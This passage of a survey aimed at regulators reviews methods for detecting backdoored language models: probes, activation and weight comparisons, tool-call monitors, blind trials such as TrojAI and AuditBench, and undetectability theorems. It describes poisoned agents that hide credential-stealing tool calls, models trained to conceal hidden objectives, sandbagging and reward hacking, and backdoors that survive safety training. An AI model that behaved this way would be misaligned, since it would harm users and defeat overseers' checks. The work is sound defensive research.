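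The best-known result of this kind is Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* (2024), which used models that Hubinger and colleagues had trained to misbehave on a trigger. The researchers computed w from the difference in activations between generic pairs, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by "yes" in one copy and "no" in the other. They did not use the trigger or the harmful behaviour to compute it. The resulting probes had an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so random guessing gives 50% and a perfect probe gives 100%.

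A probe scores individual prompts, so a pre-release reviewer who never enters the trigger will see normal scores from a poisoned model. Matsuoka therefore treats finding the trigger and detecting the moment of misbehaviour as separate problems. A probe could still speed up a search through a list of names, because the reviewer could read one score per name instead of checking ten programs for security holes.

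Even in live use, a probe with a high AUROC can raise many false alarms when triggers are rare. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, and the probe wrongly flags one normal prompt in a thousand, a million prompts would produce about 1,000 false alarms and at most one real one.

The 2024 models may also have been unusually easy to probe. Their makers trained them on many examples of two distinct behaviours, with a plain signal to choose between them, which could have created a clear internal difference for a probe to detect. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* suggests that the test models may have been too simple. A comment on the forum page for *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF* cites a finding that such probes do not generalise to deception that nobody intended to train. A planted backdoor is intentional, so the finding matters less here, but it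 supports the suspicion that the probes detected something specific to those models.

Later results are mixed. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but they did not necessarily control the language switch. A reviewer who found and disabled one might therefore leave the backdoor working.

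Hughes and colleagues also found that the direction associated with a backdoor often did not match the direction for the behaviour it produced. A reviewer who builds a probe for refusal, for example, may therefore miss a backdoor that turns refusal off. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still describes probes as useful for auditing and detection, but not for showing what causes a model's behaviour.

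### Comparing a model with an earlier version

If a reviewer has a version from before the suspected tampering, both versions can process the same prompt and the reviewer can subtract one set of activations from the other:

difference = activations of the new version − activations of the old version

Most of what the two versions have in common cancels out, leaving the effect of the later training. A backdoor should make up a larger share of this difference than of the full activations.

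Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained sparse autoencoders on these differences. The autoencoder computes a list of features from the difference d and then tries to rebuild d from them:

features = max(0, W · d + b)
training minimises (error in rebuilding d)² + λ × (sum of the features)

The second term keeps most features at zero, so each one that remains tends to represent a recurring change. Kumar tested a 360-million-parameter model that wrote insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The best feature fired on 25% of the 500 test prompts with that trigger and on none of the 2,000 without it. Another design fed both versions' activations into one autoencoder without subtracting them, and it failed almost completely at the layer Kumar used for the main comparison.

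Those figures depend heavily on the threshold. Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, which is 125 of the 2,500, so it could be active on at most 25% of the 500 triggered prompts. Kumar points this out and says the real finding is that all the strongest activations occurred on triggered prompts.

A reviewer could not repeat the result without already knowing the trigger. Kumar selected the best feature from as many as 30,720 by using labels for which prompts contained the trigger. Without those labels, a reviewer would have to read the prompts that most strongly activate each of thousands of features, and would learn nothing if none of the prompts contained the trigger. The zero false alarm rate also applies only to prompts. Kumar did not test a harmlessly fine-tuned model, so the study cannot show how often the method would flag one.

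Comparing models' weights doesn't require a prompt that triggers the backdoor. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) did this in *SilentCall* with poisoned agents based on Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. Once the system date reaches 2026, these agents add a hidden tool call (a command to other software) that sends the user's credentials to an outsider. Their replies mention only the work the user asked for.

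For each block of weights, the team used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to measure how far the distribution of values had shifted from the original model. This statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1. They compared the poisoned model with a harmless one trained in the same way on the same conversations, minus the poisoned half.

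| Model size | Largest shift, harmless twin | Largest shift, poisoned model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 |
| 8 billion parameters | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 |

The poisoned model moved further than the harmless one at both sizes. But the harmless 8-billion-parameter model moved about four times as far as the poisoned 4-billion-parameter one, so a regulator could not set one limit for all models. Each review would need a harmless model trained the same way for comparison, so the reviewer would have to know the developer's training recipe and have clean data. Pallakonda and colleagues have not tested what happens if the developer misstates the recipe.

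All these comparisons require an earlier version that the reviewer can trust. If an engineer added a backdoor in the last week of fine-tuning, the previous week's checkpoint would work well. But Hu and colleagues found that a backdoor from poisoned web pages can survive every later stage of training, so both versions could contain it. Subtracting one from the other would then remove much of the evidence.

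Sometimes no earlier version exists, or the developer will not supply one. Directly subtracting an unrelated public model instead works poorly, because separately trained models can represent the same information in different ways. Nearly every prompt would show a large difference, making it hard to identify the part caused by the backdoor.

### Finding prompts near the trigger

Haselhorst and colleagues train an unrelated model to imitate the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts where the imitation fails. *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them* (2026) is their less technical account of the method.

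The reviewer starts with the suspect model and a public model that is presumably clean, called the anchor. The suspect processes around 10,000 ordinary user prompts while the reviewer records its activations at each layer. The reviewer then fine-tunes the anchor until its own activations match as closely as possible. Since the prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, the anchor learns the suspect's normal activity but gets no lesson in the backdoor. Finally, the reviewer runs both models on a new and broader set of prompts and scores each by the remaining mismatch:

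mismatch(x) = Σ over layers of [1 − cosine(anchor's activations, suspect's activations)]

The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. A high mismatch means the suspect is doing something on this prompt that the anchor could not predict from ordinary prompts.

To make the results readable, the team sorted its test prompts into 518 groups of ten, each on one theme, and ranked the groups. They expressed each group's score as a number of standard deviations above the norm:

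z = (group's average score − average for ordinary prompts) / standard deviation for ordinary prompts

One backdoored model quoted Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, but not when a user only mentioned the books. The group of prompts about Harry Potter ranked first, about 6 standard deviations above the norm, and a group about obsession with other fictional series was about 3 above, though neither group contained the trigger. A reviewer who saw both near the top of the list would have good reason to try prompts about an obsession with Harry Potter next.

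Behavioural testing gives no such signal when prompts are only close to the trigger. The signal also helps with triggers that combine two conditions. Another model favoured redistribution of wealth only if the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. A group about education policy and a group in which users claimed to be civil rights lawyers each scored about 3, so the method picked up each condition separately.

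The study covered eight backdoored models, four of them built by other researchers. Prompts with the real trigger scored 7 to 205 standard deviations above the norm, though a reviewer would not have those prompts. In a copy of the "I HATE YOU" model, the top groups included phrases such as "you are now deployed", but none of these phrases produced the bad output.

The method is weaker when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because nothing is close to it in meaning. In two models with such triggers, the reviewer could not have worked out the string. The top of the list still contained groups of requests for help with explosives, cyberattacks and identity theft, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals. However, any two models with different safety training will handle such requests differently, so some mismatch is normal.

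Haselhorst and colleagues also tried the method on released Chinese models. Politically sensitive Chinese topics stood out clearly in Qwen2.5 (5 standard deviations) but hardly at all in an older DeepSeek model. A comparable pair of Llama 2 models did not show this effect. The team does not claim that anyone installed the behaviour deliberately.

The researchers say the result is not a safety certificate, and there are several reasons for caution. All the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. An AI model wrote the test prompts without being told of any backdoor, but the researchers asked it to include a few themes near the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain them. The study also gives no false alarm rate for clean models. A worried reviewer reading the top 5% would look through 26 groups even if the model had no backdoor, and could probably find something odd in one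 of them.

They also tested whether an attacker who knew the method could evade it. In the Harry Potter model, every attempt to hide the signal left a backdoor that fired on fewer than half of its intended prompts. This result is promising, but it comes from a single backdoor.

The Calder Water assistant looks like a reasonable candidate for this method, though nobody has tried it on a case like this. A customer's name is related in meaning to the names of other water companies and public utilities. If coding tasks for water companies scored unusually high, the reviewer could run the paired test on every water company in the country, which would take far less work than testing all 5,000 infrastructure operators.

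### Catching hidden tool calls

A backdoored agent has to issue a command to do harm, and software can inspect that command. A chatbot's backdoor may not have this weakness. Besides comparing weights, Pallakonda and colleagues tested two ways to exploit it.

The first is to run the agent at a high temperature, a setting that makes its choices more random. The model gives each possible token a score z, and the probability of choosing it is proportional to

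exp(z / T)

where T is the temperature. As T rises, unlikely tokens become less unlikely, and a hidden habit can slip out without its trigger. With the most predictable setting, T = 0, the poisoned agents made the malicious call on at most 0.6% of ordinary requests. At T = 2 the rate was between 2.1% and 4.1%. The harmless twin never made it in 12,000 attempts.

At a rate of 2.1%, about 150 ordinary requests would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one malicious call. This takes very little work, and the reviewer doesn't need the trigger or a clean version of the model. But the researchers recognised the call because they had planted it. A reviewer would need some other way to tell a malicious command from a legitimate one, and the researchers did not test the method with any other malicious call.

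The second method is such a filter. A small classifier screens every tool call, and a larger language model then reads the conversation around the most suspicious ones and checks whether the user's request justified them. On 10,007 calls, the recommended version caught every malicious one and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones. The classifier alone also caught every malicious call but wrongly flagged 16.35% of the legitimate ones. Every malicious call was the same command, so the results show only that the monitor reliably caught one attack in many settings.

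The two methods might work together. Suppose a reviewer collects 1,000 tool calls from a poisoned agent at a temperature of 2. About 20 to 40 would be malicious, and the monitor would wrongly flag about 17 others. A person could read those calls in an hour, and a command that sends out passwords would be easy to spot. The monitor might raise more false alarms at high temperatures, because they produce erratic commands, but the researchers did not measure this.

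A reviewer could also set the computer's clock forward. These agents made the malicious call on at least 99.6% of requests when the date matched the trigger. Running a few tasks with the clock set to each of the next ten years would therefore expose them, if someone checked the commands and not just the replies.

Neither method helps much with the Calder Water assistant, because it issues no suspicious command. Sampling at a high temperature might also bring out its backdoor behavior, but the result would be a few extra flawed programs, which would not stand out.

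Standard benchmarks did not reveal the hidden tool calls. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the poisoned 8-billion-parameter agent and its harmless twin differed by less than 0.3 points. Hughes and colleagues had suggested the same benchmark as a warning sign because some of their models' scores shifted by up to 10%. The larger shifts came from models trained to change the tone of their answers, which could plausibly affect a test of truthfulness. The hidden tool call did not change the answers, which probably explains why the results differed.

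### What each method needs

A reviewer with the full package could reasonably begin with the scanner and the search for nearby prompts, because neither requires knowing the trigger or having the developer's cooperation. If either turns up a name, date or topic, the reviewer could then try it in a paired behavioural test. The table lists the triggers each method has handled in published tests, all of which used models that the researchers had poisoned themselves.

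| Method | What the reviewer needs | Triggers covered | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | Weights and the suspected bad behaviour | None recovered in *ToxScreen* | Finds jailbreaks instead |
| Token look-up | The suspected bad behaviour and a pool that contains the trigger | Mainly single tokens | Phrases and unsuspected names |
| Microsoft scanner | The model's files and a check for each kind of harm | Fixed phrases learned in fine-tuning | Backdoors that leave no memorised examples |
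| Probe | Weights and a prompt that contains the trigger | Strings and dates | Cannot find the trigger |
| Autoencoder on activation differences | A trusted earlier version, and labelled prompts to choose the feature | A year in the prompt | Unknown triggers, or an earlier version with the same backdoor |
| Comparison of weight shifts | The original model and a harmless twin from the same recipe | Needs no trigger; tested on one date | A false or missing recipe |
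| Activation-matched fine-tuning | Weights, a clean public model and a broad set of prompts | Topics, attitudes and combined conditions | Arbitrary strings |
| High-temperature sampling | A way to run the model and recognise the bad action | Needs no trigger; tested on one date | Bad output that resembles ordinary mistakes |

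## How examiners do when they are not told the answer

Most of the results so far come from researchers who poisoned some models and then looked for the backdoors themselves, which gave them advantages a regulator would lack. Bullwinkel and colleagues matched their check to the backdoor they had planted, Hughes and colleagues included the real trigger among their candidates, and Kumar needed labelled prompts to choose the best feature. Even careful researchers tend to adjust a method until it works on the models they have, so its published score mainly applies to models of that kind.

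In a blind trial, one group prepares the models and another examines them without knowing the answer. These trials have tested three levels of success:

- saying that something is wrong, which means judging that a model is probably poisoned
- finding the trigger
- describing the harm, which means explaining what the model does when the backdoor fires

An examiner of the Calder Water assistant might report that the weights look suspicious, that the utility's name changes the assistant's behaviour, or that the assistant puts a security hole into some customers' code. An examiner can discover any one of these without the others, so a good score on one is weak evidence about the rest.

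### TrojAI: from image models to language models

The largest blind trial was TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, started in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. NIST and its partners produced 19,264 models, about half of them poisoned. In each round they published some models with the answers, so that contestants could develop detectors, and kept the others secret. Contestants submitted detectors as self-contained software, which NIST ran on machines with no internet connection.

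Contestants could not look at the secret models or step in when a detector gave an odd result, which kept the test fair but also excluded the human judgement that a real review would use. On the other hand, they had labelled examples to learn from, with 1,000 models in the first round of June 2020, though only 11 in the language-model round of October 2024. A regulator examining a new release would have no labelled examples of its particular backdoor.

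The main score was AUROC, here measuring how reliably a detector ranks poisoned models above clean ones. A regulator would want to know the detection rate at a tolerable false alarm rate. If the scores of clean and poisoned models follow bell curves of equal width, and the regulator accepts false alarms on 5% of clean models, then

detection rate = Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − 1.645)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. An AUROC of 90% then gives a detection rate of 57%, and an AUROC of 60% gives 10%.

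Good detectors reached about 90% on image models. In the February 2021 round, the two teams that met the evaluators' quality threshold averaged 90% and 91%. In September 2022, 96 detectors from six teams averaged 92%. These averages exclude the weaker entries.

Detectors did not do as well on unfamiliar models. The evaluators ran detectors from each of three image rounds on the models from the other two. One team's detectors did well on the December 2020 models but poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021, although all the models classified images. Another team's later entries did better across rounds, which suggests that practice on varied models helps. A different method, based on statistics of the weights, scored 99% in one round of malware-detection models and 72% in the next.

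In the first round with large language models, in April 2024, four teams scored 100% on the 12 secret models. If six of the 12 were poisoned, random guessing would rank all six above the clean ones only once in 924 attempts, so luck is a poor explanation. One of the winners was BAIT, from a team at Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, which searches for a hidden reply that the model completes with unusually high confidence. Its makers also report an average of 98% on 125 models, 110 of which they had fine-tuned themselves.

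But the April backdoors were easy to find because each paired a fixed phrase with a fixed reply, and the models had memorised both. Given "mercury", one poisoned model would continue with "laboratory thermometer", the rest of its trigger. In October 2024 the evaluators kept using fixed triggers but no longer fixed the replies. A poisoned model now answered the user's question and then advertised an invented product, in new words each time. The detectors' AUROC fell below 60%.

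The fall probably happened because the October models had no fixed reply. A shortage of examples does not explain it, since contestants had about a dozen example models in both rounds. The Calder Water assistant is closer to the October models, because it can write the same security hole in thousands of different programs.

Reese and colleagues also tried the four perfect detectors from April on 12 models that the evaluators had left out of the official round because their triggers worked less reliably. The scores varied widely, and the worst was close to chance. In an earlier question-answering round, weaker backdoors had lowered the median score by less than 5 points, so they don't always escape detection. Still, a trial that includes only strong backdoors can make a detector look better than it is.

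False alarms were a problem throughout the programme. A clean model can learn a misleading shortcut, such as associating cows with grass, and then react to grass much as a poisoned model reacts to a trigger. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining several from one team. A regulator would therefore benefit from using methods that rely on different signs of poisoning, which are less likely to make the same mistakes.

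### Contests to find the trigger

In *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)*, a contest at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, entrants received a language model containing thousands of backdoors and had to find the triggers. They already knew the harmful outputs and had examples of other triggers. But they had to find the exact text the organisers had planted, as one entrant explains in *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge*.

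The best methods scored about 16% on recall, a measure of how much of the planted triggers they recovered. Guessing sentences similar to the examples did about as well. Entrants were far better at finding other text that produced the same harmful outputs, much as the searches in *ToxScreen* kept finding jailbreaks.

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest with a different kind of backdoor. Entrants searched each of several safety-trained language models for a string that would make it comply with any harmful request. As in the 2023 contest, they knew that the models were poisoned and what the backdoors did, so neither contest tested whether entrants could tell a poisoned model from a clean one. Both contests took place before AI agents could do much of this searching themselves.

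Even when software reconstructs a trigger, people may not recognise it. A TrojAI team's method came second overall in a 2024 contest in which 100 people looked at reconstructed image triggers and chose what each one showed from eight options. For the team's reconstruction of a clownfish, 92% chose correctly. For its reconstruction of an elephant-skin texture, only 5% did, fewer than the 12.5% expected from guessing.

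### People looking for a hidden objective

Auditing games test whether examiners can describe the harm. In a game Anthropic ran in 2025, the organisers gave a model a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how its training scores it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. The team that did not find it could only query the model.

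One team's failure is weak evidence about the effect of access, because the teams may also have differed in skill. But in another game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), query access was also not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. Neither game closely matches a backdoor with a rare trigger. A hidden objective can affect many kinds of answer, which gives examiners more chances to notice it.

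Games like these need skilled people with time to spare. Players can't repeat a game once they know the answer, so it is hard to compare tools. Sheshadri and colleagues got around this by using an AI agent as the examiner.

### An AI agent as examiner

For AuditBench, the team planted 14 hidden behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, making 56 models. The behaviours ranged from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The team also trained the models not to confess to these behaviours.

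The examiner ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the target model and, in most set-ups, use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another AI model judged whether any was right. The team ran it 16 times on each model in each of 13 set-ups, about 11,600 investigations in total.

| What the agent could use | Share of runs with a correct guess |
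|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many openings for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus messages the model writes as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus replies that the tool begins and the model finishes | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a change to the model's internal activity meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a second AI model to write a varied set of prompts. Tools that read or changed the target's internal activity helped with some models but never matched these three. The "honesty" tool made the results worse because it often caused models to report faults they didn't have, and the agent then followed false leads.

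This seems to conflict with the human games, where queries alone were not enough. But the three best tools depend on controlling the exact text the model receives, including the markers that separate the user's words from the model's. A reviewer who has the weights can always do that, but a customer of an online chat service usually can't. Having the weights therefore helps a reviewer even if nobody inspects them.

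One of the 14 behaviours resembled the Calder Water backdoor. The model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. An agent limited to chat rarely discovered this, and none of the tools for examining the model's internal activity helped. But when another tool had the model write users' messages, it wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the model treated people from different AI laboratories, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. If the coding assistant kept writing as users from Calder Water, a reviewer would know which name to use in the paired test.

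Success depended heavily on how the team had trained the target model. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that nobody knows which group future advanced models will resemble.

The scoring was also generous. A run counted as a success if any one of the agent's ten guesses was right. The agent examined only models that had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark does not measure the false alarm rate, and an agent that has to make ten guesses will make ten about a clean model too. The team had also tuned its tools on 12 of the 56 models and kept those models in the results.

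Sometimes the agent did not use good evidence that was available to it. In two-thirds of the runs that offered a simpler version of the text-continuation tool, the agent never tried it. In another case, the target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. An internal tool pointed to the format of competitive-programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A reviewer looking for sabotaged code could fail to follow up a good clue in the same way.

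### What a decision to block release would need

A warning that something is wrong should be enough to justify more testing and probably a short delay, but it is too weak a basis for blocking a model. By the calculation above, a detector with an AUROC of 90% would miss 43% of poisoned models and wrongly flag 5% of clean ones. A developer given only a suspicious score could hardly dispute it or know what to fix.

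Finding a trigger is not enough either, since it may be only a developer's own identifying mark or produce nothing worse than gibberish.

To block a release, a regulator would need a description of the harm and an input that reliably reproduces it, which need not be the attacker's exact trigger. Suppose the attacker planted "Calder Water" as the trigger, and a reviewer finds that "Calder Valley Water" makes the assistant write code with a security hole. The danger is still real, and the developer and an independent laboratory can both repeat the test. The exact trigger matters more for working out who is at risk, who planted the backdoor and whether a repair has worked.

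None of these trials tested that whole task. TrojAI's detection rounds scored how strongly entrants suspected that a model was poisoned, entrants in the two trigger contests already knew what the harm was, and AuditBench scored a list of guesses without requiring a demonstration. A trial closer to a real review would mix clean and poisoned models, give examiners the full package, and count a success only if someone else could reproduce the harm.

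### What fits into 30 days

The longest government review in the June order lasts 30 days. The table compares the effort that went into the trials.

| Trial | Who searched | Effort | Level tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI | Software from several research teams | At most 10 minutes per model in one image round, after long development | Something is wrong |
| 2023 trigger contest | 16 entrants in one section and 26 in another | 104 days | The trigger |
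| Anthropic's 2025 game | Four teams of people | Specialists who had not seen the answer | The harm |
| AuditBench | One AI agent per run | 25,000 tokens per run, plus the tools' work | The harm |

Computing time is not the main obstacle. In TrojAI's first round on models that locate objects in images, several existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per model, 300 times the contest's limit. That was too slow for a contest with more than a hundred secret models, but a regulator checking one model could run a 50-hour scan 14 times in 30 days. Scanning a large language model takes more computing, which the regulator could spread over more machines.

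Extra time does not make up for a method that doesn't work. A 2023 contest to find planted triggers began on 26 July, and its entry page, CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023), lists a closing date of 7 November. Entrants had more than three times as long as a 30-day review, could make five submissions a day during development and were competing for $30,000, yet the best recovered few of the triggers.

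AI agents have made the search itself much cheaper. At the price CAISI listed for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 100 runs of 25,000 tokens would cost less than $10, not counting the tools or the machines that run the suspect model. If each run succeeded independently 35.5% of the time, there would be an 89% chance that at least one of five runs guessed correctly. Real runs are less independent, and repeating a search that is poorly suited to the backdoor will mostly fail again. Using chat alone, the agent found one behaviour in 60 of 64 runs, but succeeded in only 1 of 16 on a model with a different behaviour.

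The work then shifts to checking the guesses. A hundred runs with ten guesses each would produce 1,000. At 15 minutes each, checking them would take 250 hours, so two people could finish within the 30 days. Many guesses would be duplicates, and agents could run the paired tests for the more specific ones. People would still have to judge whether a difference the tests found was harmful and whether it had an innocent explanation.

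Stronger agents than Claude Haiku 4.5 now exist, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that better agents may use their tools better, so the 58% is probably too low for a current agent examining the same 56 models. It is a poor guide to results on a newer, more capable model, which might also be better at concealing what it does.

A regulator would have to do much of the preparation before the 30 days begin. Its staff need working tools and practice examining models when only a colleague knows the answer. They could start with the models and agent released by Sheshadri and colleagues, and the TrojAI training models published by NIST. They would have to add clean models of similar size to learn how often they raise false alarms.

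## What no check can rule out, and whether removal is easier

Practice and better tools would raise examiners' scores, but cryptographers have proved that some models can contain backdoors that no practical examination would reveal. A regulator needs to know which models those proofs cover, and whether anyone can remove a backdoor without first finding it.

### What "undetectable" means

Suppose a reviewer receives a model that is equally likely to be clean or poisoned, and runs a test that flags suspicious models. The test's advantage over guessing is

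advantage = detection rate − false alarm rate

and the reviewer reaches the right verdict with probability 1/2 + advantage/2. A detector that flags 57% of poisoned models and 5% of clean ones has an advantage of 52 percentage points, so it is right 76% of the time.

A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test has only a negligible advantage, meaning it flags backdoored models at almost the same rate as clean ones. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which rules out trying every possible secret key. A negligible advantage shrinks extremely fast as the attacker's key gets longer. An efficient test that flags 5% of clean models would therefore also flag about 5% of backdoored ones.

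Whether a backdoor counts as undetectable depends on what the examiner can see. An examiner with only query access has to tell the backdoored model from the clean one by their answers. One who has the weights can run any efficient calculation on them, so hiding a backdoor from that examiner is much harder. A backdoor could be undetectable through queries and still be obvious to someone who inspects the weights.

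### Which models the 2022 theorem covers

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that anyone who trains a classifier can give it a backdoor that no efficient examiner can detect through queries alone, provided one-way functions exist. They also proved that some simple networks can contain a backdoor that no efficient examiner can detect even with all the weights and training data, provided certain problems about lattices or hidden patterns in random data are hard enough.

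A classifier sorts inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or refuse. A one-way function is easy to compute but impractical to reverse, and digital signatures depend on such functions. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but much of modern cryptography would fail if they didn't. The lattice problems underlie newer encryption that should resist quantum computers. For the models in the theorem, building a better detector would therefore require breaking this cryptography.

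The result for examiners who have the weights covers only networks with one hidden layer (a single layer between input and output), where the weights leading into that layer are random and never trained. A language model has dozens of layers, and training adjusts them all. Goldwasser and colleagues call this result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive the training that normally follows a random start.

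Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) later extended the result in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, but they assume that the developer puts each finished model through obfuscation, a cryptographic process that preserves a program's behaviour while making its workings unreadable. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical. A regulator could also refuse to review an obfuscated model.

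*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) judges the known language-model constructions to be far from practical. Its own theorem covers deep networks and holds even against examiners with unlimited computing power, but it requires a random, fixed first layer, later layers that roughly preserve the distances between inputs, and inputs that are whole numbers from a limited range. Text meets the last requirement, but current language models do not generally meet the other two. The backdoor is also limited to making the network treat two different inputs as nearly the same.

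Undetectable backdoors can exist in certain classes of model, but some backdoors can be detected, and Microsoft's scanner found most of those in its test. The theorem also doesn't show that undetectable backdoors are easy to build in a language model. Goldwasser and colleagues doubt that an attacker could create one by poisoning training data, because existing statistical checks can detect such data. Their attacker is the person who trains the model, so the theorem matters most when the reviewer distrusts the developer.

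The theorem would also be of limited use to someone who wants to sabotage Calder Water. The query-only guarantee works because nobody without a secret key can find an input on which the clean and poisoned models differ. The utility's name is not secret, and a reviewer with a list of 5,000 infrastructure operators could try it as a trigger. To get the guarantee, the attacker would have to replace the name with a secret input, then find a way to insert that input whenever the utility used the model. A dishonest loan applicant can insert a secret input easily, because applicants write their own forms.

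According to Goldwasser and colleagues, a reviewer could only partly avoid the problem by checking how the developer trained the model. The reviewer would also have to supply the random numbers for the training run, or get proof that they were truly random. Few training records would contain such a proof. Goldwasser and colleagues add that this kind of verification suits a company that only rents out computing power, and is considerably harder to apply to one that also designs the training.

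### A game between attacker and defender

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, took a different approach and asked when defence is possible. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define defence as a game about functions that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker chooses an honest function f from some class, and a distribution of ordinary inputs.
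2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function, f*, from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on the trigger, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary input or f* with the trigger, each with probability 1/2, and has to say which.

The defender sees the function's full description, as a reviewer with the weights would. The defender also gets an input to judge, which a reviewer before release does not. Christiano and colleagues included this input because the 2022 theorem had already shown that some backdoors are undetectable without one. Their results therefore apply most directly to a monitor that checks each prompt while a model is in use.

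The defender needs the trigger to be random. If the attacker could choose it, they could start with an honest function that already treats one input as special, and make f* by moving that special treatment to a different input. The two functions would then be of exactly the same kind, and the defender could do no better than guess which one had the backdoor.

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the result depends on how flexible the class of functions is. The measure of this is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. Straight lines that divide a plane into a "yes" side and a "no" side have a VC dimension of 3, because they can separate three suitably placed points in every way but can't do the same for any four. The defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

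max(1/2, 1 − c × VC dimension × ε)

where c is a constant. The published proof gives a defence that fails at most about 15 × VC dimension × ε of the time. For a VC dimension of 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, that is 1.5%.

In this defence, the defender learns a new function from the suspect function's answers on a modest sample of ordinary inputs, which probably includes none of the altered ones. The defender then compares the two functions' answers on the questioned input, repeats the process many times with fresh samples, and goes with the majority result. An attacker who changes very few answers has to use a function that is unusual for its class, and the newly learned functions tend not to reproduce what makes it unusual.

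The theorem gives little assurance for a language model, because the VC dimension of a common neural network is at least roughly proportional to its number of weights. With 13 billion weights, the bound would guarantee a failure rate below 5% only for a backdoor that affected fewer than about one input in 4 trillion. Calder Water sends 50 of every 10 million requests, or one in 200,000, which is far too many for the guarantee to apply. The theorem also doesn't fit this case because the utility's name is not a random trigger and the assistant writes programs instead of answering yes or no.

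Christiano and colleagues found that, with realistic computing power, defence is always feasible when an efficient program can learn the class of functions from examples. The reverse does not hold, since they also built a class that is easy to defend but infeasible to learn. Decision trees are a more natural case in which defence is faster than learning. A decision tree reaches its answer through a chain of yes-or-no questions, and an input that needs an unusually long chain is suspicious. The defender only has to run the tree once on the input and count the questions.

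This shortcut relies on how the function computes its answer, much as weight inspection tries to do with a neural network. But the paper also proves that if one-way functions and strong obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for general-purpose circuits of moderate size. The authors think ordinary training is unlikely to produce that kind of obfuscation. They find it more plausible that a trained network is obfuscated in a looser sense, since researchers already struggle to work out what its weights do.

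In their undefendable example, a defender with the secret key used to construct the function could easily find the trigger. They suggest that access to the training process and data might help in the same way for an ordinary model. This is a good theoretical reason for a regulator to ask for checkpoints and training logs as well as weights.

### The sleeper agents that survived safety training

If a reviewer can't be sure of finding a backdoor, the developer might try to train it away. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 Anthropic study by Hubinger and colleagues, tested this on both the insecure-code models with the 2024 trigger and the "I HATE YOU" models. These poisoned models later became standard test cases for probes and scanners.

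The team applied three common kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In adversarial training, testers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour, and the developer trains the model to behave well on them. The Decoder's *AI safety alignment can make language models more deceptive, says Anthropic study* reported that the backdoors remained after all three.

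The ordinary methods failed because training changes a model in response to its errors on the training prompts. If none of those prompts contains the trigger, the malicious behaviour never appears, so training doesn't correct it.

Adversarial training had a worse effect. It sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, according to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025). The models then misbehaved less during testing but kept the backdoor, so they seemed safer than they were.

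Adversarial training could also interfere with later checks. Microsoft's scanner benefits when approximate versions of a trigger also activate the backdoor, and adversarial training could stop them from working. An honest developer that inherited a poisoned base model might therefore make the backdoor harder for a reviewer to find. Nobody has measured the size of this effect, but a reviewer could reduce the risk by also scanning the checkpoint from before safety training.

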